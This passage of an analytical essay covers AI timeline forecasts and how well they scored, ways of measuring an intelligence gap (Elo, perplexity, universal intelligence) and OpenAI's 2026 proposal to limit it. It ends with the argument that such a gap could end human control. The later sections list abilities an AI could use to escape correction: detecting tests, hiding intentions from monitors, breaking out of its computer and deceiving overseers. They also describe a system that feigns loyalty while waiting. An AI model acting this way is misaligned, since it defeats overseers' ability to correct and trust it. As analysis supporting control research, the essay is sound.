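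Forecasts are also very sensitive to the format of the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked half of their 2,778 respondents when the chance of an event would reach given levels, such as 50%. They asked the other half how likely the event was within fixed periods, such as ten, twenty and fifty years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Respondents were assigned at random, so the format alone doubled the estimate. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and the published forecast of 2047 gives them equal weight.

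The 69-year gap between "every task" and "every occupation" is harder to explain, but Grace and colleagues suggest several causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers before answering the question about occupations, which may have made automation seem harder. They may also have answered about when firms would *adopt* the machines, although the question told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption". This misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the question as requiring economic deployment.

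The last row comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute polled its standing panel in April and May 2026. To count, the AI had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed and, if that happened, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

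News reports tend to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which drops the condition. The experts' unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (half of 80%). They put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065. Interpolating between the two dates gives an unconditional chance of 50% around 2057.

Another question from the same panel caused a more serious problem. It asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the published report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But people with very different expectations could give the same answer. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could answer 20% because they expect a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, and so could someone who sees a one-in-five chance of progress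 so fast that every panellist would choose it.

An average forecast can change between surveys just because different people answered, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individual forecasters. This can reveal changes that comparing samples misses. In the 2019 survey, newly contacted researchers gave nearly the same date as the 2016 sample, but researchers who answered both surveys moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

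Before running their survey, Müller and Bostrom had noticed that people tend to predict AI about 25 years ahead, whenever they are asked. Their own survey gave about 27 years, and the 2023 survey and the 2026 panel both gave 24. The pattern doesn't always hold, since the surveys of 2016, 2019 and 2022 gave about 40 years. But when a predicted date stays the same distance away for more than a decade, it looks more like the respondents' way of saying "not soon, but in my lifetime" than an estimate.

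### Scoring the forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but similar forecasters have also made short-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%.

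One surprise proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. But both groups also forecast results on three other AI benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters gave the observed results chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and the experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If the four outcomes were independent, their joint chance would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. These figures exaggerate how badly both groups did, because the outcomes were not independent: the same rapid improvement in language models raised all four scores. Even so, both groups clearly underestimated progress on these benchmarks.

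The participants sometimes overestimated technological progress. They expected machines to be removing 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change.

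Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months, along with his own. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI was quite possible by 2030.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
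| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by end of 2027 | Todd: 7% | Solved in September 2026 |

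Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most people's and still far too low. The last row covers the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a prize of a million dollars. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem of this kind, and the estimate in a December 2024 survey was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. In September 2026 AI solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

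Todd identifies two mistakes behind the forecasts that were too slow. Many people, including Todd, predicted a pace between the older trend and the faster one since 2024, but progress continued at the faster pace. Todd also misread the lower end of the benchmark curves. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that still fails nearly all of a benchmark may be only a few such steps from passing most of it.

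Company leaders came out slightly too optimistic. Someone who heard them predict something within six months and assumed it would take six to 18 would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression, with only one of five settled public forecasts correct. The failed forecasts include Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

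Much of the difference comes from the scoring. The anonymous ledger counts any forecast that misses its date as a failure, however close it was, and it includes only the most attention-grabbing predictions. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so Amodei's forecast was off by months, which is a near miss under Todd's rule. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, also on the list, fails under either rule. Musk's forecast, the only one of the five about AI surpassing people in general, has also failed under both so far.

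Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. They expected the best score to reach about 90% by the end of 2025, but it ended near 80%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds no convincing explanation for the shortfall. Forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

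*AI 2027* was one of the few prominent forecasts to predict faster progress than occurred. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%. These estimates may be generous because the group was judging its own work, and the range of 70% to 90% that Todd quotes is not an independent check because it comes from the same group's blog. In November the group judged that AI's contribution to research speed was ahead of the scenario.

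Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation comes partly from a scenario he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, that described AI year by year up to 2026. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) contrasts it with the superforecasters' 2.3% and thinks it has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo deserves credit for getting so much right so early. But a story without probabilities is hard to score, because readers decide afterwards which details count. People also remember this scenario because it did well. If a hundred people had written such stories, a few would have looked impressive by luck.

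### From eighteen months to an event without precedent

When a forecaster who has been right about AI for 18 months gives a date for superintelligence, that record supports some parts of the forecast more than others. A trend-based date depends on a growth rate and a level at which AI counts as superhuman. Todd's comparisons test the growth rate but not the level, because no system has reached it. Lifland and Kokotajlo disagreed about that level by a factor of more than a hundred while working with the same data.

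The correct forecasts of mathematics scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue also count as closer to one success than to four, because all four rose quickly for related reasons. Someone who believed in 2025 that the fast trend would continue could have been right about all of them because of that one belief.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk and found none. Participants who did best on the settled questions were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as those who did worst. This is weak evidence, because there were only 38 questions and few were about AI, and it concerns risk rather than dates. Still, it counts against treating someone as an authority on the rest of the century because they forecast three years accurately.

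Forecasters can sometimes be confident about an event that has never happened. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, describes how physicists preparing the first atomic bomb test in 1945 calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws governing nuclear reactions. Nobody has comparable laws for intelligence. Scaling laws predict how a model's errors on text will fall as compute grows, but no accepted theory connects those errors to a model's ability to run a laboratory.

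Short-run results can still refute the reason behind a forecast. Many people gave late dates because they thought AI would need decades to do original mathematics, and they should now move their dates earlier or find another reason. The results are much weaker evidence against late dates based on slow learning in physical work or a shortage of data in other occupations. The panel's forecast for time horizons has held up especially poorly. In April and May, its median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The best models' 50% horizon is now about 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is usually about a fifth of that, so AI has probably reached eight hours already.

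### Objections in principle

Some critics think no track record could justify these forecasts. Benjamin Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, compares them in *The Doom Franchise* (2026) with two famous warnings about population growth. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) backed similar fears with a computer simulation. Recht argues that such models make a social anxiety look more objective than it is by turning it into charts. In his view, they also take the decision away from the public, because anyone without technical training seems unqualified to object.

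Ehrlich was right in 1968 that the world's population would keep growing, and it has since risen from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion. The famines he predicted did not follow, mainly because farmers learned to grow far more food per hectare. For AI forecasts, his error is a stronger reason to examine the step from superhuman ability to disaster, including whether people would respond in time, than to doubt that ability will keep rising.

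Recht also objects that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts". They collect what engineers and executives are trying to build, and their companies have trillions of dollars to build it. If so, the predictions are more likely to come true, since a well-funded plan is decent evidence about the future. But company leaders who beat the superforecasters may have done so because they knew their own plans, not because they understood AI better. And if progress follows the money, as Recht thinks, its timing depends on decisions that investors and governments can still change.

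Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, makes a more radical objection in a video that Häggström (2026) transcribes in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. In her view, claims that AI will become smarter than people by 2030 assume that machines will soon build machines smarter than themselves. She argues that nobody can state which operations that would require, because anyone who could would already have built the smarter machine. She concludes that the claims are "completely baseless" and that there is no rational ground for concern.

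Olle Häggström, a colleague at the same institute, replies that this argument would rule out concern about any future technology, because it uses no fact about AI except that the technology does not exist yet. Economists would also have no rational basis for forecasting growth, since they expect most of it to come from inventions nobody has made. His best example is nuclear power. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Hattiangadi's standard would justify Rutherford's dismissal, and it would also justify ignoring the letter that Szilard and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, six years before the first bomb.

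The reply defeats the argument as Hattiangadi states it. The premise about operations is also false of modern AI, because people can make something better than themselves at a task without first knowing how to do it. Developers set up a training process and discover afterwards what the model can do. They could not have written down the steps that lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they built a system that helped to find one.

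The nuclear example gives less support to forecasts of particular dates. Rutherford was wrong to be so sure that nuclear power was impossible, but anyone who predicted in 1932 that there would be a bomb in 1945 would have been guessing, because nobody had yet thought of the chain reaction. If building superintelligence still requires an idea of that kind, a weaker form of Hattiangadi's point still holds, and forecasters should spread their probability over a longer period. If present methods and more computing power are enough, the situation is closer to 1942, when physicists understood the principle and the remaining work was mostly engineering.

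### Starting odds and reference classes

Dan Williams makes a milder objection. He accepts that AI is improving quickly, but starts from the principle that "Crazy things rarely happen". He argues that a person should give low odds to the largest and fastest transformation in history before looking at the specific evidence. He admits that this objection could at most show that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale, and that they might still be right about the direction.

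Bayes' rule shows how much the starting odds matter:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone starts with a 1% chance of superintelligence by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 99, and judges the evidence of recent years to be 20 times more probable if that forecast is right than if it is wrong. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 99, or about a 17% chance, so superintelligence by 2030 now seems much more likely to them than before, but still less likely than not.

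The ratio of 20 is invented, and the main dispute is over how large it should be. Proofs of famous conjectures are very strong evidence for superintelligence if the alternative is that AI progress stalls. But they hardly favour superintelligence over an alternative in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and programming and then takes decades to master everything else, because we would expect the same proofs in that case.

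The starting figure of 1% also needs a justification. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay by a philosopher, argues that since superintelligence is possible and nothing obviously prevents it, reasonable uncertainty requires giving it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. A reader answered that it could arrive in any of very many decades, so each one should get only a tiny share of the probability. This would be sensible if the decades were alike, but no earlier decade had companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the attempt.

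A more systematic approach is to choose a reference class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes are known. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, handles a thing that has never happened. After *n* failures in a row, the chance of a success somewhere in the next *m* attempts is

m / (n + m + 1)

AI research began as a field in 1956, so there have been 70 years without superintelligence. If each year counts as an attempt, the chance within the next four is 4/75, or about 5%. But a year in the 1960s was not as good an attempt as a year now. Training compute has grown tenfold about twenty times since the first neural networks. If each tenfold increase counts as an attempt, and the next four years bring three more, the chance is 3/24, or about 13%. Multiplying the odds by the same invented ratio of 20 raises starting figures of 1%, 5% and 13% to about 17%, 53% and 74%. Someone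 can therefore go from doubting the forecast to believing it by changing only the starting figure.

A forecast of superintelligence by 2030 also belongs to three less quantitative reference classes. Prophecies of an imminent end to the world have all failed. Dated forecasts of human-level AI, from Simon's to Moravec's, have failed whenever the date came. Forecasts of AI benchmark results since 2022 have mostly underestimated progress. People usually pick the class that supports what they already thought.

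Past forecasts are more informative if they went wrong for reasons that could apply again. Failed prophecies mostly had no measurements behind them, so they are a good reason to distrust enthusiasm but not much reason to distrust a trend fitted to data. Simon wrongly assumed that early success at logic puzzles and games would soon lead to general ability, and people who expect AI to move quickly from research to every other occupation could be making the same mistake. Recent forecasts that underestimated benchmark results are evidence of how fast the measured trend will continue over a year or two. On this evidence, a trend-based forecast of next year's time horizon deserves more trust than an expert's intuition. A forecast of when AI will automate AI research deserves some trust. A forecast date for superintelligence deserves much less, because it also depends on the general ability that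 Simon wrongly expected to follow.

Lifland and colleagues have at least made a forecast that can soon be checked. If no Superhuman AI Researcher exists at the end of 2027, and no deliberate slowdown explains the delay, their later dates will deserve less weight too. If one does exist, it will confirm their estimate of how capable AI must be to replace AI researchers, which no benchmark has yet been able to test.

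## What a gap in intelligence is and whether it can be measured

The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence and the control claim both depend on how *far* an AI exceeds people. Neither has a definite meaning without a scale of intelligence on which one can compare the sizes of two gaps.

### Success across many environments

Psychologists designed intelligence tests for people, and a test that asks for the next shape in a pattern may reveal little about a program that has practised on a million patterns. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply equally to a person, an animal and a machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything the agent acts in and gets rewards from, such as a maze with food in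 it or a game with points. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum includes every environment a computer could produce.

Suppose there were only two environments, whose shortest programs were 3 and 10 bits long. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.6 in the first and a perfect 1 in the second gets a total of 0.076. An agent that scores 0.7 in the first and 0 in the second gets 0.0875, so it counts as more intelligent. In the full sum, an agent can't get a high total from one or two simple tasks alone, but any single complicated task, such as running a company, still has almost no weight.

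In theory, the formula gives every agent a score, so the gap between any two agents is the difference between their scores. But nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. K also depends on the choice of programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, for any agent a computer can run, one can choose a language that brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

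The definition is still useful for thinking about control, because it separates overall performance from performance in particular environments. An agent with a higher total gets more of what it aims for across all environments taken together, but it could still do badly in the much narrower set that matters for control, where people are trying to direct, correct or stop it.

### Faster, more numerous or better

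In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could far exceed people. It could do what a human mind does but much faster, it could consist of a great many minds working together, or its thinking could be of higher quality.

Speed is the easiest difference to measure. At a thousand times human speed, a good engineer would get through the 80,000 working hours of a forty-year career in 80 hours. But a laboratory test that takes a day would feel like almost three years to this engineer, so the advantage is largest in work that needs no contact with the physical world.

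A thousand copies of the same good engineer will easily beat one genius on a large software project that divides into parts. If the project depends on one unusual idea, the result is harder to predict. If a good engineer has a 1 in 500 chance of finding the idea in a year, a thousand engineers searching independently have an 86% chance that at least one finds it. But copies have the same training and the same blind spots, and if they all try the same things, their chance stays close to 1 in 500. Somebody must also recognise the right idea among a thousand proposals, which is easy if the proposals are proofs that a computer can check and difficult if they are business strategies.

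If the engineer could never have the idea, only better quality helps, not more copies or more speed. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader compared this to the difference between people and field mice. People can finish tasks that mice could not finish in any amount of time, and an AI might finish tasks that people never could.

The physicist David Deutsch denies that there could be a gap in quality between people and a more intelligent machine. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood, so a machine could surpass them only in speed and memory. Chess gives this argument some support, because a person with a pencil could carry out an engine's program by hand and play exactly the same moves. But if the engine does a billion operations a second and runs for one minute, a person who does one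 operation a second without sleeping needs about 1,900 years for each move. When people have limited time to act, a large enough gap in speed is as decisive as a gap in quality.

AI developers are likely to get several forms of superintelligence at once. The "superhuman coder" in the April 2025 forecast by Lifland and colleagues needed only speed and numbers. Bostrom expected that each form could eventually produce the others, because a fast or numerous workforce could do the research that leads to better minds.

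### From a ranking to a distance

An IQ score is closer to a runner's place in a race than to the number of seconds between runners. Psychologists convert a person's rank among other people into a number, with 100 as the average and 15 points for each standard deviation. An IQ of 160 means roughly a place in the top 1 in 30,000. The top place among the eight billion people alive corresponds to an IQ of about 195, so an AI with "an IQ of 1,000" has no defined position on the scale.

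Chess players have something better. Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised a rating system in which the difference D between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

In chess ratings, each additional 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. Doubling a gap therefore has a definite meaning, and the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence can be applied to chess alone. Under that definition, the AI must lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median professional. If the median professional is rated 2,500 and the best human 2,850, the threshold is 3,550. The best human would score less than 2% against a player at that level. The strongest engines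 are rated around or above it, but their ratings come mostly from games against other engines and are only roughly comparable with human ratings.

Another reader in the AI Futures Project discussion, a physicist, could not tell an engine rated 3,300 from one rated 3,700 and expected the same difficulty in comparing AIs that have far surpassed people. By the formula, the best human would score about 7 points in a hundred games against the first engine and less than one against the second. A club player rated 1,600 would need about 18,000 games to expect one point against the weaker engine. But the two engines can play each other, and the rules of chess determine who won. People can measure a gap far above their own level if they don't have to judge the performance themselves. This works for proofs and for programs with good tests, but much less well for legal advice or foreign policy.

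An Elo gap also applies only to the contest that produced it. A chess rating is based only on chess results, so a lead of 800 points doesn't show who would win a negotiation. Even within chess, the gap applies only to games in which both players start with equal pieces. A grandmaster who starts a queen ahead will usually beat an engine that would otherwise win nearly every game.

A rating can mislead even when the rules stay the same, because it averages results against the usual opponents. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats the best professionals. Pelrine used a tactic that researchers had found by training another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. KataGo's ratings were accurate for ordinary play, but not for play against an opponent who knew its weaknesses.

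### Many abilities, no single gap

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be placed on a single scale, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, but people don't conclude from this that squirrels are smarter than humans or try to measure the difference.

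Simple arithmetic supports part of this objection. Suppose an AI scores 95 at proving theorems and 40 at negotiating, while a person scores 60 and 70. If both skills count equally, the AI leads by 67.5 to 65. If negotiating counts twice as much, the person leads by about 67 to 58. The choice of weights can change even which of them is ahead, and no measurement can show which weights are correct.

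A single number works reasonably well for comparing people because someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, *g*. AI models show a similar pattern among themselves, which is why the Epoch Capabilities Index predicts their scores as well as it does. Neither pattern implies that people and models can be placed on the same scale. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described AI as "spikey" and gave its very different strengths and weaknesses as one reason its effect on jobs had been hard to predict.

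But a system that is ahead on every dimension is ahead however the dimensions are weighted. It also doesn't need to be ahead on all of them to be dangerous. A squirrel's memory, for example, has never helped it keep people out of a forest. Similarly, if an AI led on every ability that matters for control, its weakness at making clear charts and arguing about philosophy would do little to protect people.

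Which abilities are those? A system that people are trying to correct or stop would benefit from being able to:

- notice when someone is testing or watching it
- hide its intentions and actions from a monitor
- break into computers, or out of the one it runs on
- persuade or deceive the people in charge
- carry out a long plan and recover from mistakes

People would need abilities that counter the AI's, such as detecting deception and securing computers, and they can use other AI systems to help. The comparison is therefore between the AI and all the people and tools opposing it, rather than one clever person.

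An uneven profile protects people more if the AI needs all of these abilities than if it needs just one. If a takeover requires hacking, persuasion and months of planning, a weakness in any of them could make it fail. But being poor at hacking hardly matters if the system can talk an employee into giving it access. Uneven ability is a good reason to distrust a single score, but it supports confidence in human control only if the AI is weak in abilities it can't do without.

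Progress within the list will probably also be uneven. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can immediately check the result. An intruder usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, while long-term strategy gives slower and less certain feedback. AI is therefore likely to surpass people at breaking into systems well before it surpasses them at planning what to do afterwards, so its average ability would be a poor guide to either.

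### OpenAI's proposal to limit the gap

This measurement problem became a policy question on 30 November 2026, when OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that AI should increase what people can do and leave them in control, which is a reason both to keep building it and to limit it. Their first principle, quoted in a commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026), is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Their second is that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

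According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. But OpenAI did not propose an initial limit, an organisation to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. Downes therefore thinks the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That criticism is fair for the first principle, because a limit on the gap in intelligence cannot be enforced until someone can measure the gap. But it is too harsh on the second, which would stop a company that could not show its safeguards were adequate.

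OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, calling it its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers use many methods to make a model useful, but that these mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict a huge amount of text. A measure of prediction such as perplexity should therefore track the underlying progress.

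Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, on average. Suppose a model predicts a four-word sentence one word at a time and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying these gives 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is the same perplexity the model would have if it chose among four equally likely words each time. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as log-perplexity or pretraining loss. With natural logarithms, the two models have losses of 1.39 and 0.69, and lower is better.

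overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the company's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity is an odd choice for limiting how far AI may exceed people, because people are very bad at predicting text word by word. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues found that people did worse at this than even a small version of GPT-3, which could not have done anyone's job. A limit on the gap in perplexity between AI and people would therefore already have applied to systems that nobody found hard to control.

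Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, ties perplexity to people in a different way. A model with lower loss would last longer against a judge trying to tell its writing from a person's. If the judge is ideal, halving the model's remaining disadvantage doubles the amount of text the judge needs. But this scale ends at a perfect imitation of human writing, so it can't measure how far a system is above human level. It was also a poor guide to useful ability. Liu estimated that scaling up GPT until it wrote human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's GDP, but less than three years later OpenAI's models were making important discoveries in mathematics.

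On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki and published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and does not affect it. Kaplan's examples, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much loss leaves out as a result. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

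| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal losses, but the 22 points between them represent about a year and a half of progress at the rate before October 2025. GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence against the proposal, because it has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Perplexity doesn't rank these models correctly, so it can hardly measure the distance between them.

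*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer.

Kaplan's other two objections are that companies under a limit could change the number by adjusting how they train a model or the format of the test, and that they would shift effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of gaming the number. A company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

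In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would behave similarly, especially once a limit gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

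Pachocki had anticipated some of this. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties he named, including that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining and that nobody knows its floor. Text is never perfectly predictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and the significance of an improvement depends on how low loss can go. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about 17% if the floor is 0.30.

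Companies can't easily compare their figures either. Models read text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. A model with a perplexity of 16 per word predicts text as well as one that splits every word into two tokens and has a perplexity of 4 per token, since 4 × 4 = 16. OpenAI and Anthropic also test on different text. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

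Perplexity could still be useful for slowing development. Mowshowitz thinks each company could start by comparing only its own models, and a company that agreed not to go below a certain loss would at least give up one source of progress. Larsen and colleagues also call a limit good, though less good than other proposals, and would include it in a larger set of measures. Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

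Kaplan would also measure several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, according to oaoage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI's first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

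Measuring oversight directly doesn't require a unit of intelligence. Suppose a company's monitors catch 95% of the rule violations that testers plant in one model's work, but only 60% in its successor's. The company knows that its control has weakened, regardless of how perplexity has changed. But the result is only as reliable as the test, because a successor that recognises planted violations might be hiding others that the testers never thought of.

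## The argument that a gap in intelligence ends human control

A very capable system may still be easy to switch off, so anyone who claims that a large enough intelligence gap ends human control has to explain how. People have offered explanations since 1951, but the version that most often reaches the public leaves out many of the steps.

### Four things people call control

Control in the strict sense, the ability to direct, correct or stop a system whether or not it chooses to comply, is narrower than the everyday word, which covers four situations. They usually occur together but can come apart:

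| | Pilot and autopilot | Owner and manager |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience: the system follows orders | The autopilot flies the heading the pilot enters | The manager carries out the owner's instructions |
| Correction: people can change its course or stop it | The pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand | The owner dismisses the manager |
| Design: people set its aims in advance | Engineers decided years ago how the autopilot would respond | The owner chose the manager and wrote the contract |
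| Welfare: people live well without directing it | The passengers arrive safely | A retired owner lives on the dividends and never attends a meeting |

Control, in the strict sense, means the ability to correct a system. An autopilot holds a course more precisely than most pilots, but the pilot still controls it because the autopilot can't block the disconnect button. So people can control a system that is better than they are at its task.

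Even with a switch, people can correct a system only if they know when something is wrong and what to do about it. In 2018 a faulty sensor caused an automatic system on Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, to push the nose down repeatedly. Two cockpit switches would have cut power to the motor the system used, but Boeing had not told pilots that the system existed, and all 189 people on board died. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes a similar point with an imaginary remote control for the universe, which gives its owner little power if nobody explains the buttons.

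The owner of a company often knows much less about the business than the manager does, but keeps control because courts, banks and the police will take the owner's side if the manager refuses to leave. However, most of what the owner knows about the company comes from the manager. A manager who could falsify the accounts convincingly might follow every instruction for years and still be impossible to correct, because the owner would never learn that there was a reason to act. Obedience is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is under control. A loyal system and one waiting for a better moment behave the same way until someone gives an order that only the loyal one would follow.

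People could also lose control and still live well. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination is illegitimate power over people, incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, and disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the course of civilisation. If AI systems ran the world and looked after everyone, people would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated, like a retired owner who couldn't come out of retirement. Bales adds that power over others need not disempower them. For example, a basketball coach decides how the players train, but the players agree to this and benefit from it.

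### What each author added

In 1951 Alan Turing said, with hardly any argument, that he expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, and that people should then "expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In a BBC talk the same year he considered keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but did not discuss whether they might prevent it.

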